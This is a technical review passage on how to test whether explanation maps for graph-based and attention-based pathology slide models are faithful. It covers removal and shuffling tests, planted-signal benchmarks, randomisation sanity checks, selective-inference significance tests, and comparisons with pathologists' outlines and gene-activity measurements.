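Deleting c raises the output from 0.83 to 1.50, although c contains no tumour and isn't next to any. Part of the rise, from 0.83 to 1.25, occurs because the final mean now covers two patches instead of three. This would also happen in a model without a graph. The rest occurs because b has lost a neighbour, so its own average gives more weight to the tumour in a.

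Leaving a node out of the pooling step avoids this disturbance but doesn't remove all of the node's influence. The output is still 0.50 without node a, because the tumour's value has already passed to b. Setting features to zero keeps the edges, but a real encoder may not represent normal tissue as zero. Zeroing works here only because the single feature measures the amount of tumour.

The shape of the highlighted region also affects the result. On a grid where each patch has eight neighbours, deleting a solid block of ten by ten patches affects the 44 patches around it, while deleting 100 isolated patches can affect as many as 800. A scattered map could therefore change the prediction more than a compact one, and look more faithful, simply because deleting its patches damages more neighbourhoods. Comparing it with randomly chosen patches would not fully correct for this. A fairer control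 would remove the same pattern of patches from another part of the tissue.

The argument that removal is harmless therefore applies only partly to graph models. They also process slides of different sizes, and real tissue has edges and holes, so a slide with a missing patch is not always an unusual input. But a slide with hundreds of small holes may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What tests on other graphs show

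Work on graphs outside pathology has examined this problem more closely. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge from blocking the message it carries. Suppose a node averages the values of three neighbours, 6, 0 and 0, to get 2. Deleting the edges to the two zeros raises the average to 6. Blocking only their messages leaves it at 2, because the model still divides by three.

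The two operations give identical results in a network where each node adds up its neighbours' messages with fixed weights. They can differ if the network averages the messages (as Jaume and colleagues' model does), adjusts for the number of neighbours (as the model behind GraphCAM does), or uses attention on the edges (as MUSTANG does).

Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the edges for each model, one based on deleting edges and the other on blocking messages. They tested both rankings with both operations. In 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and model where a difference was possible, the comparison between the rankings depended on the operation used in the test. In nine, each ranking did better on the test that matched its construction. In another nine combinations, where the theory predicted no difference between the operations, the results agreed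 apart from tiny rounding errors.

The datasets contained artificial graphs, molecules and online discussions, and the tests removed edges instead of nodes, so the size of the effect may be different for tissue. The mechanism still carries over, because deleting a node also deletes its edges. Anyone comparing maps from a graph model needs to report exactly what the software removed and what it recomputed afterwards. Otherwise, one method may score higher because its calculation resembles the test.

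In the same experiments, repeated GNNExplainer runs on the same graph often produced edge rankings that correlated only weakly, which adds to the doubts about its learned mask. Removing the edges ranked highest in one run therefore tests that run's map and is weaker evidence about the method in general.

A method called GInX-Eval retrains the model on the reduced graphs, so that it is tested on the kind of graph it was trained on. The retrained model may use different evidence from the original, so this approach can show whether the remaining graph still contains useful information, but not whether a map was faithful to the model that made the diagnosis.

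The quality of a map also depends heavily on the model it explains. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, applied the same gradient method to eight kinds of graph model on eight datasets, none from pathology. For each prediction, they selected the top 10% of nearby edges and combined a necessity test and a sufficiency test into one score. On a scale where zero means no better than random edges, three models averaged between 24 and 31 points, and the other five averaged 14 or less. GraphSAGE, one of the better models, scored 12 on one dataset and 52 on another. A good result for a gradient map on one tissue graph model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

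### A shuffling test on cell graphs

In *HiGATE*, Dad, He and Shen (2026) ran a related test on pathology graphs. HiGATE builds one graph of cells and another of tissue regions, and passes information both ways between them. Most of the experiments used PanNuke, a collection of images about 64 micrometres wide. The model identifies the type of each nucleus and the organ the tissue came from.

Dad and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the important cells. They then shuffled the features of the highest-scoring 10% of cells, which left the number of nodes unchanged. Accuracy fell by 61.3%, compared with 18.7% when they shuffled the same number of randomly chosen cells. This is direct evidence that the scores identified cells the graph model relied on.

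They also removed cells. Removing the top 10% lowered accuracy by 0.76, while removing random cells lowered it by 0.18. Accuracy was 0.79 when they kept only the top 10% and 0.21 when they kept only random cells. Scores for individual nodes correlated at 0.82 with the loss of accuracy after removal, compared with 0.58 for integrated gradients at a single scale, 0.51 for GNNExplainer and 0.47 for Grad-CAM.

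Removing random patches changed the score by only 0.001 in Li and Su's slide models, but here disturbing a random tenth of the cells caused a considerable drop. PanNuke images contain about 24 nuclei on average, so a tenth is only two or three cells, but a graph this small has little redundant evidence. Message passing may also spread the disturbance to neighbouring cells. The difference between the effects of disturbing important and random cells is therefore more informative than the 61.3% fall alone.

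Shuffling features can change the edges in a HiGATE graph. The model connects cells partly by how similar their features are, and after training it gives this similarity more weight than distance. If the software rebuilds the graph after shuffling, the selected cells get new neighbours, and part of the fall in accuracy could come from the changed edges. Repeating the test with the original edges fixed would separate the effect of the changed edges from that of the shuffled features.

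A slide with thousands of patches is likely to contain much more redundant evidence than an image with 24 nuclei, so disturbing the top-ranked nodes might change the prediction far less even if the map were equally faithful. To grade whole breast cancer slides, Dad and colleagues sampled 20 patches per slide, processed each one separately and combined the results. A removal test on those 20 patches could show which ones the grade depended on, but not whether the sample had missed important tissue elsewhere on the slide.

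## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests can show that one map is more faithful than another, but nobody has the correct map of a real slide to compare them with. Researchers can instead build a task in which they choose the patches or nodes that determine the label, train a model on it, and check whether the model's maps highlight them. If the model learns a different rule from the one used to set the labels, a faithful map will look wrong. A good test therefore also needs evidence that the model relies on the planted signal, such as a prediction that changes when the researchers insert it.

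### Artificial marks on real tissue

An early test in pathology used single patches and no graph. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained a network to recognise cancer in patches of 200 by 200 pixels. In the corner of every cancer patch, they replaced a square of 5 by 5 pixels with a single colour close to that of the stain. On some patches the square was hardly visible. The network classified every test patch correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. A single heatmap made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was enough to show that the network relied on the square and not on the tissue.

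Those heatmaps had a value for every pixel. The square covered 25 of a patch's 40,000 pixels, so a map with one value per patch would have shown only that the cancer patches mattered, and it would have looked correct. Most maps of slide and graph models are of this coarser kind.

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) applied the test to whole slides in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*. They used CAMELYON16, a collection of 399 lymph node slides with and without breast cancer metastases, and a model with attention pooling but no graph. They altered patches only on slides with metastases, so the alteration predicted the label. In separate experiments, they pasted in a short text, added a red line imitating a pen mark, or applied a blur. In one design, they altered patches on every slide with metastases and varied the number of patches. In the other,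 they altered about half of the patches on each affected slide and varied the number of slides. The model's AUC generally rose with the amount of alteration in both designs, though less in the second.

To score the maps, the researchers ran each model on every test slide with and without the alteration, and kept only the slides on which the alteration changed the predicted class. A slide passed if altered patches were more common among the 20% of patches with the highest attention than on the slide as a whole. The researchers call the share of slides that pass "confounder robustness". They also report the correlation between the attention weights with and without the alteration, which is low if the alteration redirected the model's attention.

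The maps followed the altered patches less closely when fewer slides carried the marker, especially if the marker was a pen line or a blur. Developers are most likely to face this condition, since real pen marks tend to appear on a minority of slides. Blur strongly lowered the correlation, but the researchers suspect that blurred patches produce erratic features, and therefore erratic attention. A map that changes after an alteration doesn't necessarily point to the alteration.

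The pass mark is also low. On a slide with 1,000 patches, half of them altered, the top 20% contains 200 patches, and the slide passes if at least 101 of these are altered. A random map would pass about half the time, so a confounder robustness of 0.5 may be no better than chance.

A slide can't pass this test if every patch on it is altered, because altered patches are then no more common at the top of the ranking than anywhere else. The scanner trace described earlier also affects every patch, and an attention map would probably miss it because the trace gives no patch much advantage over the others.

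A map that highlights a red line may still miss a subtle tissue pattern, because the artificial marks looked unlike anything else on the slide and always counted as evidence for cancer. Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge that real confounders may be subtler, and they also tried a more realistic signal, the variation in nuclear size across a slide. Removing the patches with the largest nuclei from slides with metastases lowered the AUC more than removing the same number of random patches. However, this tested the model rather than the map, because the patches a map should have highlighted were gone. Luo and colleagues came closer to a suitable test when they copied suspicious normal patches into cancer-free slides, because the signal they planted was real tissue. Failure on an artificial mark is more informative than success, since a method that misses a red line is unlikely to detect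 a subtle change such as slightly coarser chromatin.

The slide test would need a different layout for a graph model. If half the patches are altered at random and each has eight neighbours, only about 0.4% have no altered neighbour, so almost every node would contain some of the marker after one round of message passing. Placing the altered patches in a compact group would keep the right answer distinct from the rest of the slide.

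### Evidence for and against a class

Hense and colleagues tested maps on three tasks in which some items count against a class or matter only in combination. Each example is a set of handwritten digits. *CAR-MIL* later reused two of the tasks, 4-Bags and Adjacent Pairs. In 4-Bags, the class depends on the digits 8 and 9. In Adjacent Pairs, it depends on consecutive digits from 0 to 4, so a 2 matters only if the set also contains a 1 or a 3. In the third task, Pos-Neg, a set is positive if it contains more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9.

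For each class, the researchers marked every digit as supporting evidence, contradicting evidence or irrelevant. The scores in the table measure how well each method ranked the supporting digits at the top and the contradicting ones at the bottom, with 1 as a perfect score. The first number in each cell is for attention pooling and the second for TransMIL, neither of which uses a graph.

| Method | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
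|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Score of each item alone | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Attention did little better than random on Pos-Neg. The answer depends on both groups of digits (4, 6 and 8, and 5, 7 and 9), so the model is likely to give both groups high weights and the digits from 0 to 3 low weights. The correct ranking for a positive set, however, puts 5, 7 and 9 at the bottom, below the irrelevant digits. Attention has no negative values for evidence against a class, so it can't rank influential digits below irrelevant ones.

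Scoring each item alone worked well on Pos-Neg, where a digit always counts in the same direction. It did worse on Adjacent Pairs, because a 2 gets the same score whether or not a 3 is present. Hense and colleagues found a more serious failure on a real slide of a head and neck tumour. A TransMIL model gave the whole slide a score close to 0 for human papillomavirus, but every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own. They saw similar behaviour on several other slides. Graph models may well have the same problem, since scoring a node alone also removes its context.

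LRP scored best in five of the six comparisons, and integrated gradients scored best in the other. Hense and colleagues designed the LRP variant and two of the tasks, but LRP also scored well ahead of attention in the later patch-removal benchmark.

These scores measure agreement with the designer's rule, which can differ from faithfulness to the model. The contributions in an additive model sum exactly to its logit, yet they scored only 0.68 on Pos-Neg. The model's AUC on that task was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for ordinary attention pooling, so it had not fully learned the rule, and its contributions may have correctly described an imperfect model. The same doubt applies to all the results on Adjacent Pairs, where attention pooling and TransMIL had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92.

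### Planted patterns in graphs

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) reports a planted-signal test on a graph model. The researchers studied gene networks, in which nodes are genes and edges join genes whose proteins are associated. For the test, they generated graphs of 8 to 12 nodes and gave each node a single number to represent a gene's activity. The model used three rounds of message passing, a plain average over the nodes and a linear classifier.

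In the simplest task, called the needle, one node determined the label. Saliency (the plain gradient) ranked that node first on every test graph. GNNExplainer did so on 90% of graphs, and integrated gradients and LRP on 70%. In the other three tasks, the signal covered several nodes. The table gives the average share of each map's total absolute attribution that fell on the planted nodes.

| Planted pattern | Saliency | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | LRP |
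|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub: a central node and its neighbours | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Pathway: five connected nodes, equally important | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cascade: five nodes of increasing importance | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

In the pathway and cascade tasks, 5 of the 12 nodes carried the signal, so a map that coloured every node equally would score 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer scored only slightly higher. GNNExplainer still ranked one of these five nodes first on every pathway graph. This fits its design, which rewards leaving out nodes that are not needed for the prediction.

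The test probably overstates how well integrated gradients and LRP work. Nodes outside the pattern had values close to zero, drawn from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the hub task, the central node had a value of about 0.8 and its neighbours about 2, with the sign depending on the class. LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both scale a node's score by its value, so the background nodes score low almost automatically. If the hub has four neighbours, a map of the raw values, made without any model, would put about 88% of its colour on the planted nodes, which is better than saliency and not far below the 93% for integrated gradients. Irrelevant patches on a slide don't have near-zero features, so the advantage could be smaller there.

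The choice of LRP rule also made a large difference. In a separate comparison on the three larger patterns, two rules ranked a planted node first on every graph, while two others, one of which passes back only positive contributions, did so on only 60–64%. On the needle task, no rule succeeded on more than about a third of graphs, but the model was only about 80% accurate this time, so some of the fall from the earlier 70% may come from the model rather than the maps.

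GNNExplainer should also tend to leave out relevant nodes on tissue graphs, because message passing and average pooling work in much the same way there. The exact scores should differ, because a tissue graph has thousands of nodes with hundreds of features each, and three rounds of message passing reach only a small part of it, whereas they can cover most of a 12-node graph.

Higgins and colleagues also applied the methods to real breast cancer data, where the importance that integrated gradients assigned to a gene's surroundings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the gene's number of connections. Such a correlation is less of a concern on a patch grid, where most nodes have eight neighbours. But in a cell graph that drops long edges, cells in crowded tissue keep more connections than isolated cells and might score higher partly for that reason.

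### Maps from a model with random weights

A map can highlight the right place because of the input and not the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the map at each step. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what it learned. They also compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

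The tests used ordinary image models, with no slides or graphs. When the models lost their learned weights, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Most of what the model had learned was therefore in the signs, which is a good reason not to average absolute values when computing patch scores, as contrastive integrated gradients does.

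The result of the check depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version.

Developers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to patch-level maps of an image model and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". A map can depend on the weights and still rank the patches badly, so that conclusion is too strong. Plain gradients passed the check in 2018, but two simple gradient methods performed close to a random ordering in the patch-removal benchmark on slide models.

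The randomisation check needs some care on slide models because the patch encoder stays fixed, and its features already separate tumour from normal tissue to some extent. A randomly initialised attention scorer still gives similar patches similar weights, so its map may outline the tumour, in red on one run and in blue on the next. In a graph model, message passing with random weights still blends neighbouring patches, which would make the map look smooth and anatomical. Developers could randomise everything after the encoder several times and show the resulting maps next to the trained model's map. If a pathologist finds the random maps just as convincing, a neat outline is poor evidence that the model learned anything in training.

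### Checking whether the arrangement matters

The correct result of shuffling the patches' positions is also known when only their arrangement separates the classes. In *Spatial Blindness*, Li and Su paired the clustered-digit task described earlier with an easier one, in which positions are random and the label depends only on whether a 9 is present. On the easier task, attention pooling had an AUC of 0.998 and TransMIL 0.995. On the clustered-digit task, where the label depends on whether five odd digits lie close together, both were close to guessing, with TransMIL at 0.532. Both models could recognise digits, so they failed specifically on arrangement.

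Li and Su also ran the shuffling test on real slides. The table shows the change in AUC for one representative run of each model. ResTopoMIL is their own graph model.

| Model | Breast lesions | Prostate grading | Lung subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | +0.0004 | −0.0004 | +0.0002 |
| TransMIL | −0.0025 | −0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| ResTopoMIL | −0.0656 | −0.0374 | −0.0143 |

TransMIL was built to use context, but shuffling changed its AUC barely more than it changed the AUC of attention pooling, which ignores positions. In the related study described earlier, PatchGCN's drop on prostate grading was between those of TransMIL and ResTopoMIL.

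ResTopoMIL's larger drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model was trained to respond to shuffling, with a penalty if the graph branch produced similar features for the real slide and a shuffled copy. Wrong edges can also lower performance directly. When Li and Su trained the model with random edges, its AUC on prostate grading was 0.83, compared with 0.90 from composition alone. Part of the drop after shuffling may therefore come from adding false neighbours rather than from losing useful information about the tissue.

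The clustered digits would also make a good test for maps. ResTopoMIL solved that task almost perfectly, so it almost certainly used the arrangement of the digits. A faithful map of a positive set should highlight the five odd digits, but not once they are scattered. A map that highlights them equally in both cases reflects the digits themselves and not the arrangement that decides the label.

### A significance test for highlighted patches

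The test by Hashimoto and colleagues compares each highlighted patch with a similar normal one and corrects for how both were selected. It treats each patch's features as a fixed signal plus random noise and measures the distance between the two patches. It then works out which distances would have led to the same two patches being selected, and compares the observed distance only with those.

Simulations in which every patch was normal by construction showed why the correction is needed. When only patches above the 99.99th percentile of normal attention counted as highlighted, the uncorrected test raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while the corrected test stayed close to 5%. With a lower threshold, the uncorrected test raised too few alarms, because choosing a similar reference patch makes the distance small.

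On CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 3.7% of 297 highlighted patches on normal slides and 57% of 1,962 on slides with large metastases. The test could not distinguish the remaining 43% on the cancer slides from similar normal tissue, but some of these patches may still be tumour, since a non-significant result does not prove that a patch is normal. The 5% error rate applies to each patch separately. The nine cancer slides averaged 218 highlighted patches each, and if that many normal patches were tested, about 11 would differ significantly by chance.

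The calculation relies on the model having no graph. Without message passing, a patch's attention score before the softmax depends only on that patch. In a graph model, the score also depends on the patch's neighbours, so the correction would have to account for their features too.

Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, developed such a test for a graph model of brain-wave recordings, where each node is a short stretch of signal from one sensor. It uses class activation mapping, a simple relative of Grad-CAM, to divide the nodes into a highlighted group $V^+$ and an unhighlighted group $V^-$, leaving out those in between. It then compares their average feature totals:

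$$T = \frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{v \in V^+}\sum_i x_{v,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|V^-|}\sum_{u \in V^-}\sum_i x_{u,i}$$

Here $x_{v,i}$ is feature $i$ of node $v$ before message passing. The p-value again corrects for the fact that the map chose the groups.

A total makes sense for voltages, but less so for the features of a patch encoder. Two tissues can differ in hundreds of features and still have the same total if the increases and decreases cancel out, so the test could miss a real difference. The test could also be too easy to pass, because any encoder produces different features for tumour, fat and connective tissue. A map that consistently highlighted one of these tissues would probably give a significant result even if the model's prediction did not depend on that tissue.

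## Comparison with pathologists' annotations and with measured tissue features

For real slides, a pathologist's outline of the tumour is a common substitute for a planted answer. Many papers compare a map with such an outline and present a close match as evidence that the map is right. The comparison measures plausibility, and a close match is also evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful map would be less likely to match the outline.

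### Overlap with a tumour outline

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the area that the map highlights and $B$ is the area that the pathologist outlined, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the outline contains 100 patches and the map highlights 120, of which 80 lie inside the outline. Together the two areas cover 140 patches, so the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match.

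A map gives every patch a value, so researchers also need a threshold above which a patch counts as highlighted. Zheng and colleagues tested GraphCAM, their method for a graph-transformer, on 20 lung slides, ten of each cancer type. A pathologist who co-authored the paper marked tissue regions on each slide, and the team sorted these regions into tumour and non-tumour. They took each slide's highest IoU over all thresholds, and these maxima had a mean of 0.817 and a standard deviation of 0.165.

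Choosing the best threshold for each slide requires the outline, which a pathologist reading a new slide doesn't have. The best threshold was 0.6 on one example slide, where the IoU was 0.857, and 0.2 on another, where it was 0.733. Any single threshold applied to all 20 slides would give a mean IoU of at most 0.817, and probably less. Zheng and colleagues report that the overlap stayed fairly consistent as the threshold varied, which suggests the loss might be small.

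However, even a poor map would give a consistent overlap on slides that are mostly tumour. At the lowest threshold the map highlights all the tissue, so the IoU equals the share of the tissue that is tumour. If tumour fills 70% of the tissue, the maximum IoU over thresholds is at least 0.70 for any map. A score of 0.817 would be impressive on slides with 10% tumour but unremarkable on slides with 75%. Comparing GraphCAM's score with that of a random map on the same 20 slides would show how much GraphCAM adds.

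The mean overlap also combines correct and wrong predictions, and GraphCAM's maps may be uninterpretable when the prediction is wrong. A high mean on a test set therefore gives little assurance about misclassified slides, where a pathologist most needs a warning.

### Highlighted nuclei and measurable properties

An outline marks all tumour the same way, but pathologists distinguish diagnoses by properties such as the size and shape of nuclei. Jaume and colleagues used these properties to build a test for cell graphs of breast tissue. In their dataset, BRACS, three pathologists had labelled 4,391 regions from 325 slides by consensus as benign, atypical or malignant. The graph model reached an F1 score of 74.2% on the three classes.

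They wanted an alternative to checking whether the highlighted nuclei preserve the prediction, a test that GNNExplainer passes almost by design. They reasoned that a good map should highlight nuclei that differ between the diagnoses. They measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values must shift to become the other.

Suppose a method highlights three nuclei in benign tissue with areas of 30, 35 and 40 square micrometres, and three in malignant tissue with areas of 60, 70 and 80. Pairing them in order of size gives differences of 30, 35 and 40, so the distance, which is the average difference, is 35. Three randomly chosen nuclei from each tissue might have areas of 30, 40 and 50 in the benign tissue and 35, 45 and 60 in the malignant tissue. Their distance is 6.7, so they separate the classes much less well than the highlighted nuclei.

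Jaume and colleagues computed such distances for five properties: size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity (the texture of the staining). They put all measurements on a common scale, repeated the calculation for the top 5, 10 and so on up to 50 nuclei, and combined the results. The test therefore covers only the highest-scoring few per cent of a region's nuclei.

They also asked three pathologists to rank the properties by how useful they are for telling each pair of diagnoses apart. The agreement score is the correlation between this ranking and the measured separations, summed over the three pairs, so its maximum is 3. The other scores in the table are also totals over the three pairs. The third column is calculated from the first two and gives the average separation when each pair's best property is left out.

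| Method | Best property | Average of five properties | Average without the best | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 4.57 | 0.72 |
| Graph Grad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 5.04 | 1.16 |
| Graph Grad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 5.00 | 1.14 |
| Relevance propagation | 6.07 | 4.44 | 4.03 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | 2.90 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer separated the classes best, but its lead came from nuclear size, the property that gave the largest separation for all three pairs of diagnoses. Without it, GNNExplainer fell behind both versions of Grad-CAM. Jaume and colleagues also computed totals that count the benign–malignant pair twice, since confusing those two is the most dangerous error. In these totals, GNNExplainer still came first on separation and Grad-CAM++ on agreement.

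The agreement scores are less certain than the separations. Each correlation is calculated from five properties, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The highest value for any method was 0.59. Grad-CAM++'s correlations with the pathologists were 0.58 and 0.59 on the two pairs that include malignant tissue, but −0.01 on benign against atypical, the pair that was hardest for the model.

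Relevance propagation agreed with the pathologists no better than random nuclei did, although it separated the classes better. It did well in the later removal tests and digit tasks, but those used other models and other propagation rules. The rule used here ignores the sign of the weights, so the poor result may apply only to this version.

The average separation was larger for the pairs that the model classified more accurately, which Jaume and colleagues interpret as better classification leading to better explanations. With only three pairs, a simpler explanation is also possible, namely that some diagnoses differ more in their nuclei, which makes them easier both to classify and to separate. Random nuclei did not show the pattern, but that does not rule this out, because a random sample also contains connective tissue cells and immune cells, which would dilute the differences.

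A map can get a high separation score without being faithful to the model. A program with no classifier could highlight the largest nuclei in every region and, because malignant nuclei tend to be larger, would probably separate benign from malignant tissue very well by size. The scores show that the highlighted nuclei differ between diagnoses in ways a pathologist would recognise, but not that the model relied on those differences.

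### Localisation in later studies

Results on whole slides with graph models are mostly visual. In an early example, *Histopathology Whole Slide Image Analysis with Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning* (Chan, Cendra and colleagues, 2023) used CAMELYON16, the lymph node dataset with outlined metastases, to compare GNNExplainer with a method that removes one patch at a time. GNNExplainer produced a smooth map with many highlighted regions, while the removal map concentrated more on the tumour. On the breast cell graphs, GNNExplainer's maps had been almost black and white, so its behaviour depends on the graph and the settings.

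The removal method of Chan and colleagues scores a patch by how much the model's error, measured against the true label, changes without it. On a slide that the model gets wrong, the map would therefore show which patches helped or hindered the correct answer. A pathologist with a new slide doesn't have the true label, and using the predicted label instead would change what the map shows.

Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues compared the attention maps of several newer models in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025). On a prostate slide, the graph model PatchGCN gave high attention to scattered patches of healthy tissue. Its AUC on that dataset was 0.981, the highest among the models without a transformer, so a model can classify slides very accurately and still produce a map that looks wrong. On a CAMELYON16 slide, none of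 the methods found the whole tumour. These are single examples without localisation scores, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

The paper calls the highlighted healthy patches false positives, which is correct if the map is meant to locate tumour. The map may still be accurate as an explanation, because it shows the attention weights the model used for pooling. Message passing can spread attention to healthy patches that touch a tumour, but it would not easily explain isolated spots far from one. PatchGCN may have used that tissue as evidence against cancer, or given it weight for no useful reason. Removing the patches and rerunning the model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

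Castro-Macías and colleagues reduce the spots by changing how a model trains. They add a penalty for differences between the raw attention scores $f$ of neighbouring patches:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between patches $i$ and $j$, or 0 if they are not neighbours. In a chain of three patches with edge weights of 1, the scores 0, 3, 0 give a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18, while 3, 3, 0 give a penalty of 9. Training therefore favours continuous regions over isolated peaks. The graph appears only in this penalty, and the simpler version of the model passes no messages between patches when it makes a prediction.

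Tumours usually form continuous regions, so the penalty should improve the match with pathologists' outlines simply by smoothing the map. The model still uses the smoothed weights for pooling, which would not be true if the developer blurred the map afterwards. The method also estimates a variance for each attention score, and on the example slides this variance was high for many of the patches that were wrongly highlighted or missed. If this holds on more slides, a map of the variance could warn pathologists where the attention map may be wrong.

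Vu and colleagues report that, for models without a graph, maps from contrastive integrated gradients closely match the tumour outlines on CAMELYON16. The baseline, which consists of patches from tumour-free slides, probably contributes to the match. Tumour patches differ from these in many features, and the method multiplies each gradient by that difference, so tumour would tend to score highly even if the gradients carried little information. The same would happen with a graph model that used this baseline.

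### A better match from a map the classifier did not produce

Mondol, Millar and colleagues (2025) score graph-based maps numerically in *GRAPHITE*. They used breast tissue cores, which are small cylinders sampled from a tumour. A breast pathologist outlined the tumour on 53 cores without access to the patients' clinical or molecular data. The classifier has no graph and pools the patches of each core by attention. A separate graph network then connects patches at three magnifications and produces its own attention maps.

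The classifier's attention had a mean IoU of 0.38 with the outlines, compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 0.34 for FullGrad, another gradient method. The graph maps alone scored 0.37. Combining them with the classifier's attention raised the score to 0.39, and adding FullGrad raised it to 0.41. GraphCAM's score of 0.817 is not directly comparable, because it was computed with the best threshold for each slide and on a different kind of tissue.

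The source of the modest gain matters more than the gain itself. The graph network trains after the classifier, on two objectives that don't include the classifier's prediction. One makes each patch's features resemble the summary of its core while keeping them distinct from those of other patches. The classifier's training helped shape the graph network's input features, but the classifier never uses the graph network's attention. In the final map, the base weights are 0.6 for the graph part, 0.3 for the classifier's attention and 0.1 for FullGrad, before adjustment for the strength of each map's highest values.

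Most of the values in the map with the best overlap therefore played no part in the classifier's prediction. The map may detect tumour better than the classifier's own attention does, but it is doubtful as an explanation of the classifier. Mondol and colleagues nevertheless present it as revealing the basis of the classifier's predictions.

The training data are another reason for caution, because all the tumour samples were cores from one clinical trial, while all 140 benign samples came from four whole slides. The team normalised the stain colours to reduce differences in how laboratories prepared the two kinds of sample, but the classifier could still have learned to recognise such differences, and measuring overlap with the outlines would not reveal this.

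### From agreement to faithfulness

The argument for treating agreement with pathologists' outlines as evidence is that maps unrelated to the tissue would be unlikely to mark the tumour repeatedly. GraphCAM's maps matched the outlines on most of 20 slides, which came from a different collection than the training slides. On two example slides, models from five training runs highlighted the same regions.

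This rules out chance, but an unfaithful map can also follow the tumour for a systematic reason. How much a match should raise confidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose faithful maps match the pathologist's outline on 90% of slides. One match then multiplies the odds that a map is faithful by 9 if unfaithful maps match on 10% of slides, but by only 1.125 if they match on 80%. The second case seems closer to the truth for tumour outlines, because tumour usually looks very different from its surroundings and any method that responds to unusual tissue will tend to highlight it.

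More slides don't solve this problem. Each of the 20 matches would multiply the odds again only if the slides were independent tests. A method that highlights whatever looks unusual would match on all 20 for the same reason, so later matches add little to the first. The five training runs aren't independent either. With five-fold cross-validation, any two runs share about three quarters of their training slides, and these runs also used the same patch encoder and rules for building the graph. Their agreement shows that the maps are stable, but unfaithful maps can also be stable.

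A poor match is just as ambiguous, since a faithful map should miss the tumour when the model does. On some slides, for example, Luo and colleagues' metastasis model seemed to treat normal tissue as evidence of cancer. A faithful map of those slides would highlight that tissue and so overlap less with the pathologist's outline. A developer who picks the mapping method with the highest IoU may therefore discard the one that best reveals the model's faults.

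Agreement with pathologists' annotations is more informative when other evidence shows what the model uses. If removing the tumour reverses the prediction and removing the same amount of other tissue does not, a faithful map should highlight the tumour. A developer could also compare GraphCAM's maps for different classes. If the map for "normal" overlaps with the tumour as much as the map for the predicted cancer does, the overlap reflects where the tumour is and has little to do with the diagnosis.

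### Maps and gene activity

A molecular measurement can provide a more specific reference than an outline. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many spots across a tissue section. They divided four breast cancer slides with these measurements into squares of up to 10 by 10 patches and added up a gene's activity in each square. They then trained a transformer without a graph to predict this total from the tissue image. Training did not use the values at individual spots, so these could serve as an independent check on the maps.

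They trained on three slides and tested on the fourth, for two genes, FASN and ERBB2. The predicted and measured totals correlated at 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. They then compared the patch scores with the gene activity measured there. For FASN, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and single-patch scores correlated with measured activity at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the remaining slide, integrated gradients and single-patch scores still correlated moderately, but relevance propagation did not. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on the third and about 0.15 on the fourth. Attention did worst for both genes.

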